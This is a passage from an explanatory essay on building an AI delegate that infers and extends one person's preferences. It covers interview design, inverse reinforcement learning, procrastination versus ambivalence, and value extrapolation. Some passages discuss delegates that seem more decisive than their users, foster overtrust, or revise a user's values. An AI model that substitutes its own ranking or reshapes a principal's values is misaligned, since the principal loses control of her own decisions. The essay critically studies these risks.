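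Guo and colleagues compared these methods on their one volunteer, using a model with seven billion parameters. Seven friends ranked the model's replies alongside the volunteer's real ones. Fine-tuning helped more with everyday chat, where style matters most, while retrieval and a related memory system helped more with questions about opinions and preferences. Fine-tuning plus retrieval worked best, beating retrieval alone in 69% of paired comparisons and fine-tuning alone in 61%. The friends still ranked the real replies highest.

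One question was whether the volunteer preferred the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of small ones. The volunteer chose big cities. The model with only fine-tuning answered that it was a tough choice because both had their appeal, and asked what the other person thought. The model that also had a memory replied that small cities were too slow for it. The first reply is useless to a principal who wants decisions, even if it sounds like them.

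Other comparisons also favour combining methods. Shi and colleagues found that a small fine-tuned model with a memory passed as a specific person 44% of the time in three-minute chats with people who knew them, against 25% for the best prompted model, though sounding right helps a lot in such a test. Shaikh and colleagues trained a model to look up its own notes on similar moments, predict the user's next actions, and learn from what the user then did. It scored 79% higher than ordinary fine-tuning and 39% higher than prompting. But only 17% of its predictions matched the user's actions well, or 26% when it was highly confident.

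A delegate needs a record of its principal even if its model was trained on other people's choices. Centaur is a model fine-tuned on ten million choices by over 60,000 participants in psychology experiments. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), digital twins built on Centaur performed worse than those built by prompting GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model.

These results suggest using fine-tuning for Mara's voice, retrieval for her opinions and past decisions, and a short profile for standing instructions that she can check. The models that Guo's and Shi's teams fine-tuned were tiny by late-2026 standards, and Gwern expects larger models to learn more from each example, so the gap between fine-tuning and retrieval may narrow. The builder should keep the original material, with dates, to retrain when a better model appears. Dates matter because old messages can mislead. In Guo and colleagues'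 tests, the replies matched the volunteer's wording better as the history grew to about eight years, then slightly worse as it grew further.

### How to choose the next question

Mara will not sit through 728 questions. Active learning is a set of methods in which the learner picks the examples it learns from, and here it means picking the questions that will help most with the decisions ahead. The delegate would go through these steps:

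1. List the decisions it expects to face, such as the next few months' job offers.
2. Estimate how likely Mara is to say yes to each.
3. For each question it might ask, estimate how likely each answer is and how that answer would change the estimates from step 2.
4. Ask the question that is expected to remove the most uncertainty.
5. Update the estimates and repeat, until no remaining question is worth her time.

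Information theory provides a measure of uncertainty called entropy. If the delegate thinks Mara will accept an offer with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected gain from a question is the entropy now, minus the average entropy after hearing the answer:

gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

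Suppose the delegate estimates a 50% chance that Mara wants the next doubtful offer. She once let a job offer from a museum lapse.

| Question | Expected answer | Chance she wants the offer, after the answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you like being paid on time? | Almost certainly yes | 50% | 0 bits |
| Tea or coffee? | Could be either | 50% | 0 bits |
| Were you relieved when the museum stopped writing? | Could be either | 10% if yes, 90% if no | 0.53 bits |

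A question is therefore not worth asking just because its answer is hard to predict, as the question about tea shows. Kinzinger and Hartmann ranked their 728 questions by how evenly the German respondents' answers were spread, expecting the most evenly spread to distinguish people best. Adding questions in that order worked no better than adding them at random. They added 182 at a time, which may have left little room for selection to matter, but their ranking also ignored how much each answer would help predict the others.

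Xu and colleagues built a questioning system that represents a person as 32 numbers, each with a margin of uncertainty. Before each question, it draws 64 possible versions of the person from within those margins and calculates which unasked question would reveal most about the answers to be predicted. It stops when the best remaining question would reveal less than a set fraction of what the best first question would have revealed. On the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about social and political values, it stopped after about 8 of 131 questions. Those eight gave 94% of the improvement in accuracy that a person's full set of answers gave, and the first two alone gave 70%. On a smaller American survey, it asked a quarter of the available questions and got 63% of the improvement.

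Their system had first learned from thousands of other people which answers tend to go together. Nobody has a comparable survey of freelance translators and their job offers. Gwern's interview prompt doesn't need one. It has a language model draft many questions, write several answers the person might give to each, and then pick the most interesting question. In the transcripts, he sees it find questions with highly variable answers, and he often needs a break after answering one. This method depends on how well the model can imagine Mara's possible answers. Gwern also suggests training several copies of the model and treating their disagreements as a sign of uncertainty, which would help show what to ask about.

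A question may not be worth asking even if it reduces uncertainty. If there is an 80% chance that Mara wants an offer, and her answer would change that to 65% or 95%, the delegate would accept the offer either way. It should prioritize questions whose answers could reverse a decision, especially when the decision will come up often or could have serious consequences for her.

### Thirty students and ten shareholder votes

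A class at Stanford's business school tried several ways of interviewing in the spring of 2026. In *Training AI to Govern for Us*, Hall, Fleming and Mayhew (2026) first asked thirty undergraduates to vote yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without telling them the votes would later serve as a test. A week later, each student explained their views to an AI agent in whatever way they liked. Software saved the answers in a file and copied it into the agent's prompt, with no fine-tuning. The agents, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, then voted on the same ten proposals.

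The article describes five styles of interview:

- **Adaptive questioning.** One student opened with a paragraph on the issues she cared about, such as labour and gender. After about twenty questions she noticed that the agent kept returning to them, so she asked for ten quick questions that it expected her to find hard. It moved on to gun control and healthcare.
- **Debate.** Another student answered a handful of questions, then told the agent to ask about his values and push back on his answers. It regularly summarised what it had learned so that he could respond.
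- **Written rules.** A student answered only five questions, but each time he set out the rule behind his answer, the evidence to use and the exceptions. His rule on emissions also covered pollution and deforestation, but he told the agent to keep ESG (investors' shorthand for environmental, social and governance issues) separate, with its own logic.
- **Self-audit.** After ten questions, a student asked the agent what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on matters they had not discussed. It guessed that he wanted companies to be transparent but did not want to constrain them. He had never put it that way and thought it exactly right.
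- **Reading list.** A student had the agent read the newsletters she follows and write a statement of her values from them.

On average, the agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Two agents matched all ten votes, and both belonged to the students who had used adaptive questioning and debate. Hall and colleagues conclude that asking hard questions and arguing about the answers is probably a good approach. They put the odds of two perfect scores by coin flipping at about 1 in 4,600. That figure is correct for 22 agents, but for 30 agents the odds are about 1 in 2,450.

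The agents were already known to do better than coin flips, so coin flipping is the wrong comparison. If every agent had a 62% chance of matching each vote, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.62¹⁰, or about 1 in 119, and the chance of two or more perfect scores among thirty agents would be 2.6%. That is still unlikely, but the calculation assumes that all the students were equally easy to predict. If ten agents instead matched 80% of the time and the other twenty 53%, the average would still be 62%, but the chance of at least two perfect scores would rise to about 31%.

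Some students may have had more consistent or more typical views, so their agents might have done well after any interview. The students also chose their own styles, and the article gives no scores for the other three. A teacher would have to assign the styles at random and test the agents on many more votes to find out whether debate works.

The students had voted before the interviews, so an interview that changed someone's mind, for better or worse, would have lowered the agent's score. The test measured how well agents recovered the opinions students held before the interviews, rather than their reflective preferences.

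### Inspection and correction in Habermolt

However good the first interview is, the delegate will get some things wrong and the principal will change. Habermolt, the website where agents debate for absent users, repeats the process. The agent interviews its user and writes what it learns in a free-text memory. It checks for new debates on a schedule set by the user, joins those it judges it has enough information for, and writes an opinion from its memory. The user can later edit the opinion, ask the agent to rewrite it or withdraw it, and edit the memory.

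Users forget to look, so the site sends each of them a weekly email. Another model compares the agent's recent actions with the agent's memory of the user, and the email starts with the action most likely to misrepresent the user. This check can catch an opinion that departs from the memory, but not a mistake in the memory itself.

Low and colleagues report that only 8 of the 91 users with an agent on the site ever revised one of its opinions. Most corrections updated the agent's memory, but this changed only future opinions, and the user had to find and fix each old one by hand. The site also could not distinguish between an agent's mistake and a user's change of mind. Low and colleagues propose asking the user which it was, and dividing the memory into entries that people can trace to the opinions each one produced.

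Low stakes may explain some of this neglect. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Habermolt's builders write that nobody bothers to check their agent if the debate won't change anything. Mara has more reason to check, since her delegate can commit her to a month's work. But she asked for a delegate because she puts off dealing with her inbox, and she may put off a weekly email asking her to review its decisions, as she did the offers.

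### When the interviewer supplies the opinion

An interview can create the opinion it appears to discover. Habermolt's builders give the example of a debate about banning social media for children under 15. If the agent asks a parent how worried they are about children's mental health online, the parent leans towards a ban. If it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online, the same parent leans against one. Either answer would go into the memory as the parent's view, and the agent would repeat it in later debates.

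The danger is greatest where people have no settled view, which is also where a more decisive delegate has the most to do. Partly for this reason, Fell (2026) studied household energy in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*. A language model used survey answers to write a description of each of 12 British participants. The participants then corrected their descriptions and tried out their agents in interviews planned to last an hour. Most came to feel the agent represented them well, and some felt it expressed their preferences better than they could.

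Each participant and their agent then separately answered questions about five new scenarios, and their agreement was mixed. The agents' answers were more abstract and decisive than the participants', and more like one another. Fell argues that helping to build an agent can be an "overtrust engine" that raises people's confidence in the agent without showing them where it is wrong. With only 12 people and no comparison group, he couldn't measure how much of their trust came from taking part. But his result is a warning for anyone who asks for a more decisive version of themselves, because an agent may sound decisive only because the underlying model tends to sound that way. Students in the Stanford class felt a similar unease. Claude sometimes produced a principle that felt right once they saw it written down, but at other times they felt they were letting it think for them.

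A builder can reduce the risk by changing how the delegate asks questions. The delegate should let Mara answer in her own words before it offers a guess, and it should ask important questions twice, on different days and with opposite framings. It should store the exact question with her answer and mark whether she volunteered an idea or only agreed to one. A later reader can then give less weight to a principle that the model proposed and she accepted at the end of a long session. Mara also needs to be free to say that she doesn't know. If she says this about the museum job, the delegate should record that answer rather than a weak yes.

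## Read hesitation and inconsistency in the record

An interview can't cover everything, so the delegate also has to infer Mara's values from what she did and what she left undone. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, and a machine learns by trial and error to score highly. The inverse method starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

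Pure imitation doesn't need a reward function, but a reward function can guide decisions in situations the record doesn't contain. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. It used 110 million Google Maps trips, far more data than the sixty job offers available to Mara's delegate. It learned how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

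### The noisy-choice formula

Nobody chooses with perfect consistency, so the usual method allows for error:

P(a) = exp(α U(a)) / Σ exp(α U(b))

P(a) is the probability that the person picks option a, and U(a) is how much they value it. The sum covers every available option b, including a, so the probabilities add up to 1. Because exp is the exponential function, a small advantage in value makes an option somewhat more likely, and a large one makes it much more likely. The number α measures how reliably the person picks what they value most. At α = 0 they choose at random, and as α grows, they get closer to always choosing the option they value most. The formula is still in use, and *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applies a version of it to AI agents' actions.

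Software infers values by finding the U that makes the observed choices most probable. Suppose it treats all of Mara's offers as alike and lets her accept, decline or ignore each one. She accepted 40%, declined 20% and let 40% lapse. When α is 1, the best fit gives accepting and ignoring the same value and puts both above declining by ln(40/20), or 0.69. The formula implies that Mara likes ignoring an offer as much as taking it. Raising α to make her more decisive doesn't help, because her refusals gradually disappear and the delegate ends up accepting half of all offers and ignoring the other half.

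These values fit her behaviour perfectly, but Rawat and Rust point out that anyone can get a perfect fit by setting each option's value to the logarithm of how often the person picks it.

They also explain that the two fields they survey interpret the randomness differently. Economists usually attribute it to reasons the chooser can see but the observer can't, whereas work on inverse reinforcement learning builds in a preference for varied behaviour. Mara, for example, may accept one brochure and ignore a seemingly identical one because the second client was rude to her on the phone. A delegate that treats this as error will correct a sensible choice. Gwern says that research on training chatbots similarly tends to dismiss differences between people's preferences as noise.

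Even a perfectly rational person's values can be hard to infer. Mara might accept an agency's dull manuals because she likes them, or because they lead to better work in its literary department. If that department closed, she would keep accepting manuals only if she liked them. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine their values, except for an added constant. But the proof assumes that the person chooses rationally in both.

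### Why watching more behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour π is the result:

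p(R) = π

An observer sees only the person's behaviour, π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because the planner can be one that produces this behaviour whatever the person wants.

Suppose Mara always accepts legal contracts and always lets museum jobs lapse. Here are four explanations:

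| What Mara wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Legal work but not museum work | She does what she wants |
| Both kinds of work | She does what she wants, but freezes when a client is prestigious |
| Museum work but not legal work | She does the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She accepts legal contracts and ignores museums out of habit |

All four predict the same replies, so a thousand more offers of these two kinds would not rule any of them out.

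Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, may not pick out the right explanation of Mara's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. By this measure, the explanation that Mara does the opposite of what she wants is about as simple as the explanation that she does what she wants, because the program only has to reverse two signs. The habit explanation is also simple, because it contains little beyond the information that any explanation needs to generate her behaviour. The explanation that she freezes needs an extra clause about prestigious clients, so it is less simple, although her friends might find it the most believable.

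A realistic account of anyone's biases would need many such clauses. One of the paper's examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to specify by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate explanations are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language. They also argue that the true explanation is more complicated, but label this a conjecture.

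An observer needs normative assumptions to choose between the explanations. These are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. People share many of them, so they can usually understand one another. A language model has probably learned many of them from human writing, so it is unlikely to conclude that Mara always does the opposite of what she wants.

But people don't agree on all of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If a delegate attributes Mara's silence to nerves, it is partly applying somebody's idea of how a sensible freelancer behaves. The delegate's builder should write such assumptions down where Mara can read and correct them.

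### Four readings of the lapsed offers

Mara's 24 lapsed offers have at least four plausible explanations. She may not have wanted the work and found it easier to ignore the client than to say no. She may have wanted to reply and kept putting it off. She may have been ambivalent, with reasons on both sides that she couldn't weigh against each other. Or she may have been sensibly waiting for a fact, such as another client's dates, that didn't arrive in time.

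| Reading | Share of offers she wants | Lapsed offers a decisive delegate would have accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Silent refusal | 24 of 60 (40%) | None |
| Failure of will, if she would have decided them like the rest | 24 of 36 (67%) | About 16 |
| Real ambivalence | Unsettled for the 24 | The counts give no answer |
| Sensible waiting | Depends on the missing facts | Those where the facts turned out well |

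The figure could be even higher than 67%. If Mara freezes mainly over work she cares about, she may have wanted all 24, which would make it 48 of 60, or 80%.

The figure of 16 assumes that she would have accepted lapsed offers at the same rate as the offers she answered. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested a similar assumption by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each participant answered 15 questions. One group of 62 could say "flip a coin", while another of 60 had to pick a patient. The first group cast 581 votes for the more popular patient in each pair, 74 for the other and 275 for the coin. The more popular patient's share was 89% in this group when coin flips were excluded, compared with 83% in the group that had to choose.

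So the undecided would have favored the popular patient less strongly than the decided did, but they would not have split evenly, because counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient gives only 77%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have become votes for the popular patient. Mara may likewise have stayed silent on closer decisions than the ones she made, in which case 16 is somewhat too high. But allocating an imaginary kidney is very different from deciding about a brochure, and one experiment can't supply her number.

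The 24 offers may also have different explanations, so the delegate should consider each one separately.

### Failures of will and sensible waiting

One way to avoid misreading a bias is to build it into the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. They multiply the value of anything d days away by

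1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth slightly more than $100 in 30 days ($3.44 against $3.23). The person plans to wait for the larger sum and changes their mind when the day comes.

Under the same formula, Mara can lose a job she wants. Suppose writing a reply takes 8 units of effort and the job is worth 14 units to her, starting the day after she replies. Replying today is worth −8 + 14/2 = −1, so she would rather not. Replying tomorrow is worth −8/2 + 14/3 = 0.67, which seems better than never replying. She faces the same calculation each day until the offer expires. A delegate using only the noisy-choice formula would infer from her silence that she had a low opinion of the job.

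In Evans and colleagues' main example, a simulated person chooses between a vegetarian café and a doughnut shop. A naive planner sets out for the café, passes the doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated planner foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. The researchers gave their model three episodes in which the same person ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once. The model calculated a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, whereas a model that did not account for giving in to temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

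Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% chose the café. With a margin of error of seven points, they may have been evenly split. The example shows that a person's most frequent choice may not be the one they prefer, but three episodes leave plenty of doubt. In another experiment, where the person might not have known which places were open, false beliefs and ordinary preferences both came out as more likely explanations than temptation. Mara may similarly have ignored an offer because she wrongly thought the deadline had passed.

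Procrastination is also hard to distinguish from sensible waiting. In *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2019) considered someone who must finish a task, such as a tax return, before a deadline. The effort it takes varies from day to day, so even a patient person may wait for an easier day. An observer knows exactly how likely the person is to finish on each day, but not how much effort each day would take. Heidhues and Strack prove that any pattern in which finishing becomes likelier towards the deadline fits any degree of impatience, if the effort varies in the right way. This holds both for people who predict their own impatience perfectly and for people who don't expect it at all. In one example, the person has no bias towards the present, but an observer who guesses wrongly how the effort varies estimates that they discount everything after today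 by between 18% and 44%.

So knowing when Mara replied, or that she never did, will not settle which it was. Heidhues and Strack found that it would help to know, for each day, how much the person would pay to have someone else finish the task immediately and without hassle. In their example, five days of answers were too few, but twenty were enough.

Mara's delegate can run an easier version of this test because it can do the writing for her. It could draft an acceptance and a refusal and ask her to choose one. If she starts answering the same day, the effort of writing was probably the obstacle. If she leaves both drafts untouched, the obstacle was probably something else. The delegate could also send reminders to check whether she forgot some of the 24 offers.

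### When neither option is better

Ambivalence is different from indifference. If Mara is indifferent between two jobs, an extra $50 for one should decide it. But suppose one job would get her name on a novel and the other would pay for her daughter's braces. An extra $50 may leave her as stuck as before, which would mean she was never indifferent. Philosophers and economists call her preferences incomplete, meaning that she neither prefers one job nor regards the two as equally good.

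*Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (Gerasimou, 2016) retells a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and left with neither. He would have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop. Gerasimou gives three reasons for putting off a choice, and each would leave a different pattern in Mara's log. If she finds a kind of job unattractive, she would ignore it even when it arrives alone. If she can't compare two jobs, she would accept either one alone but neither when both are available. If having too many options is the problem, she would stop answering whenever she has enough offers, whatever they are.

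McElfresh and colleagues turn several such reasons into formulas by treating indecision as a response with its own score. In their conflict model, an option's score is its advantage over the alternative on its weakest feature. Suppose that, compared with declining, a job is 3 points better for Mara's income and 2 points worse for her evenings. Accepting then scores −2 and declining scores −3. If saying nothing scores 0, she will probably say nothing. A delegate that adds up the points gets +1 and accepts, so it makes the trade-off between income and evenings that Mara couldn't make.

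Making her choose anyway may yield slightly less consistent choices to learn from. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) studied this with headphones. Participants saw 26 different selections from five models. Some had to pick one each time, while others could pay a small fee to put the choice off, and about a third of these did so at least once. Among those who could defer, 71% made choices that never contradicted one another, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. Correcting for the fact that people who defer make fewer choices, and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves, shrank the gap from 14 points to about 4.

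The difference was larger among participants who scored as indecisive on a personality questionnaire. Of these, 78% were consistent when they could defer and 47% when they couldn't. Decisive participants were about equally consistent either way. This comparison doesn't include the same correction, but it suggests that forced answers from someone like Mara would be a poor guide to her values.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues warn that deferral alone doesn't prove that preferences are incomplete. They also borrow the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between tentative incompleteness, where the person lacks information, and assertive incompleteness, where their values are in unresolved conflict. Mara's sensible waiting would be tentative because more facts would end it, but no fact about braces or novels will tell her how to rank them. Sometimes the preference doesn't exist yet. *Who Are We Recommending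 To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Spotify, distinguishes preferences people can state in advance, such as a nonstop flight under $500, from those they construct by seeing the options and reflecting. Mara may not know whether she wants to translate a memoir until she has read a chapter.

*Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* studies people who follow a cautious rule of leaving their options open when in doubt. The rule works badly for job offers, because an offer expires if Mara doesn't answer it.

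### When her words and her choices disagree

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which people's choices imply, from stated preferences, which people report. Both can mislead. Choices mislead when someone has a habit they want to quit, like Owen's betting or, in Evans and colleagues' example, daily smoking. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

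Suppose Mara wrote in January that she wanted more literary work, but has since let four novels lapse. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) suggests asking why her preferences seem to have changed. Earlier preferences seem the right standard if someone has given in to temptation, and later ones if their circumstances have changed, for example through illness or parenthood. So the January message is the better guide if Mara kept taking quick brochure jobs because they were easier to start, but her recent silence may be the better guide if she had a baby in March.

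Stated preferences also depend on who is listening. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used a language model to infer people's values from their chats and built a separate profile for each relationship. Eighteen participants supplied 79 chat logs, and the model rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on ten values, such as achievement, security and tradition. A profile built from some of a participant's chats could then help identify who they were talking to in others, at twice the odds of guessing, which would mean being right about 67% of the time instead of 50% with two equally likely partners. The differences the model found also matched those that participants had reported before they saw their profiles, though far from perfectly.

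Neither test shows that such a profile can predict a decision, and Koo and colleagues don't regard any one profile as more authentic than the others. So if Mara sounds ambitious with clients and tired with her sister, the delegate should keep both and note who she was talking to.

Their system also had the model record "no data" when a conversation contained no evidence about a value. Without this option, the model tended to give low ratings to values that people had not discussed. A delegate needs the same option for lapsed offers, or it will treat missing answers as refusals.

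### Evidence that separates the readings

Other parts of the record, and a few well-chosen questions, can help to distinguish the four readings.

| Evidence | Silent refusal | Failure of will | Real ambivalence | Sensible waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How she feels after the offer expires | Relieved | Annoyed with herself | Relieved and sorry at once | Depends on how the missing fact turned out |
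| What she told friends | "I hope they stop writing" | "I keep meaning to answer" | Arguments for both sides | "I'll know when the other dates come through" |
| What happens if the client extends the deadline | Still no reply | A reply at the last minute, or another lapse | More drafts, no decision | A reply soon after the fact arrives |
| Her answer when asked directly | No | Yes | "I really don't know" | "It depends" |

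None of these clues is conclusive. People can regret losing an offer they would have turned down, especially if a colleague took it and did well. If asked directly months later, she may give an answer that makes her past behaviour look more sensible than it was. The delegate should therefore combine several clues and avoid counting the same one twice.

For instance, Mara told her brother that she kept meaning to answer the museum. Suppose the delegate had thought refusal and failure of will equally likely, and had set the other readings aside. If she says such things about 40% of the offers she wants but puts off, and about 5% of those she is quietly refusing, the odds become 8 to 1 in favour of failure of will, or 89%. Then the delegate notices that her brother had recommended her for the job. This gave her a reason to say it to him even if she didn't want the job, so the 5% rises to perhaps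 20%. The odds fall to 2 to 1, and the probability that she wanted the job drops to 67%.

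## Extend the person's values to new cases, and decide where to stop

Working out why Mara ignored the museum's offer explains only that offer, which has expired. The next one may come from a games studio or require three months abroad, and her record may contain nothing like it. To answer as she would, the delegate has to extend her values to the new case, and each time it does, it adds something she did not supply.

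### Four kinds of extrapolation

The additions range from a single fact to a change in what she cares about.

| Kind of extrapolation | Mara's case | Does it need her consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a factual mistake | She avoids an agency because it takes 90 days to pay. It now pays in 30. | No, but the delegate should tell her |
| Applying a stated principle to a new case | She refuses gambling adverts. A studio wants her to translate a children's game that sells mystery prizes. | The first time, unless her stated reason plainly covers the case |
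| Settling a conflict between two values | A novel would put her name on the title page, but the fee won't cover her daughter's braces. | Yes |
| Revising a value | She looks down on commercial translation, an opinion she took from a teacher. | Yes, after she has thought about it herself |

Consent here means that Mara accepts the conclusion as her own. Whether the delegate may reply to a client before she accepts it depends on the stakes.

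Correcting the payment terms doesn't change Mara's values. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, compares this sort of help to bringing a friend lemonade when they ask for orange juice and the fridge contains only lemonade. The delegate should still mention the correction, because she may have another, unwritten reason for avoiding the agency.

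How far a principle extends depends on the reason behind it. If Mara refuses gambling adverts because they take money from people who can't stop, her refusal probably covers the mystery prizes, but it doesn't if her reason is that a betting firm once failed to pay her. A delegate that stored only the rule would have to guess, so it should also store her reason and, later, her ruling on the game.

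The record doesn't show whether Mara would put the novel or the braces first. A similar problem on Arbital involves someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once, pick the one the person would enjoy most, or leave the choice alone and just make sure that nothing is poisonous. The helper could also explain that these preferences are circular and ask what the person wants now. If the answer varies wildly with the wording of the explanation, one of the simpler options is better. Adding green peppers because the helper likes them doesn't help the person. The delegate can likewise show Mara the novel, a well-paid manual and a free month side by side, but if it ranks them itself, the ranking is the model's and not hers.

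A delegate that has read everything Mara ever wrote is most likely to extrapolate too far by revising one of her values. For example, it may notice that her contempt for commercial work appears mainly in messages about that teacher, and infer that she would drop it if she saw the pattern. She might, but she might instead decide that the teacher was right.

It isn't enough that she would approve afterwards. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) scores a course of events, τ, by how a person sees it at some later time T:

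J(τ) = D(τ; θ_T)

Here θ_T stands for the person's preferences at time T, and D is high if they would by then prefer some readily available alternative, so a low score means lasting approval. The score depends on the choice of T and on preferences that the events themselves may have changed. In the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a paper on extrapolating one person's values, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that a version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin a great idea. He doesn't want anyone to take that as a reason to give him heroin. A year of writing nothing but adverts might similarly leave Mara content with adverts. A builder should want her to approve a revised value both before the change, once she understands it, and afterwards.

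### Distance, muddle and spread

Yudkowsky (2004) set out the general idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He asks what a superintelligent AI should do for all of humanity, but begins with an example about one person. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives Fred box A respects his decision but not his volition, which is roughly what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more like the person he wishes to be.

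Fred's case is harder if he comes from islands where nobody has heard of AI and has to decide how to program a friendly one. He would first need years of education. Different versions of him would probably write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of those versions as himself.

In a third story, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

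He uses three measures to tell such cases apart. He calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them, but a builder can implement a rough version of each.

| Measure | What it means | What a builder could record |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the result to the present person, and how firm the steps towards it are | Whether Mara agrees after one sentence, after an evening of reading and argument, or never |
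| Muddle | Self-contradiction, including cases where the person would complain whatever happened | How often her answers reverse under the opposite framing, and how often her choices go round in a circle |
| Spread | How unpredictable the result is | How evenly the predicted verdicts divide when the conditions vary |

A delegate can find every step of an argument plausible and still reach a conclusion Mara would not accept, and this risk grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose an argument has five steps and Mara has a 90% chance of accepting each, independently of the others. Her chance of accepting all five is then 0.9⁵, or 59%.

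To measure muddle, the builder can have Mara compare sets of three jobs, two jobs at a time. Two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, so coin flips would give circular answers in 25% of sets. If Mara's answers are circular in 3% of sets, she has a ranking that the delegate can extend. If the figure is close to 25%, her comparisons may contain no ranking.

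Spread can be measured with the entropy formula that helped to choose interview questions. If 70 of 100 predictions are that Mara would accept, the spread is 0.88 bits out of a possible 1. It could be this high because Mara has decided but the delegate knows too little about her, or because she hasn't decided. Asking her will reduce the spread if she has decided, but if she hasn't, she will say that she doesn't know, and more data about her past won't help.

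Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should stop where the friend would no longer readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should go no further. His reasons are that people are bad at extrapolating one another and have a strong evolved urge to meddle in others' lives for their own good. Software didn't evolve that urge, but it can also be bad at extrapolating, and its training may have given it a habit of trying to improve people.

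A program that only predicts behaviour will predict that a thirsty man drinks a glass of bleach he takes for water. In the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky proposes splitting the model of the man's decisions into beliefs and values, replacing his beliefs with better ones, and running the model again. The modelled man then asks for water. The same method works on Mara's belief about the 90 days. It works badly on her opinion that commercial translation is second-rate, which is partly a belief about the work and partly a value. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that the two can't be separated from her behaviour alone.

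### Which ideal version of Mara?

Even if a builder solved that problem and could simulate Mara under better conditions, somebody would still have to choose the conditions. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values* argues that different reasonable choices can produce different idealized values, and that no neutral fact determines which choice is right.

One of his examples is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would convert her too. Should her ideal self have read it? She would call it brainwashing now, but once converted she would say the book had opened her eyes. The order of experiences also matters, since a person who meets an admirer of the Stoics at twenty may end up with different values from one who meets her at forty, even if both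 eventually read the same books.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure. The first is to look for one that is best for everybody, and the obvious candidate is full information. Rosati's objection that a fully informed self would be a stranger applies here too, and that self couldn't settle a conflict between two things it cares about using information alone. Requiring "vivid imagination" or "a calm mood" as well is already a value judgment.

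The second option is to use whatever procedure the person favours now. People are often torn about this too, and they may favour a procedure that locks in their present mistakes. The third option is to use the procedure their ideal self would favour, which is circular. This standard is also too easy to satisfy, since a brainwashed person may approve of the brainwashing.

Mara faces a small version of the same problem. She could reflect for a month at home with her bills paid and a pile of novels, or spend the month with a full-time literary translator and look through the translator's accounts. Both would be informed and unpressured. The first might lead her towards fiction and the second back to manuals, so a builder who chose between them would be helping to choose her career. It would be better to ask her which conditions she trusts, perhaps a free weekend with the contract and her own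 accounts, and a talk with her sister.

Carlsmith allows that ideal selves who disagree about a great deal may still agree on some things. For example, none of his own plausible ideal selves wants to spend his resources on eating bricks. A delegate can rely on such agreement more confidently than on any single ideal version of Mara. If every reasonable way of imagining her reflection ends with her refusing to work unpaid for a rich client, the builder's choice among them hardly matters.

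### Synthesising one person's preferences

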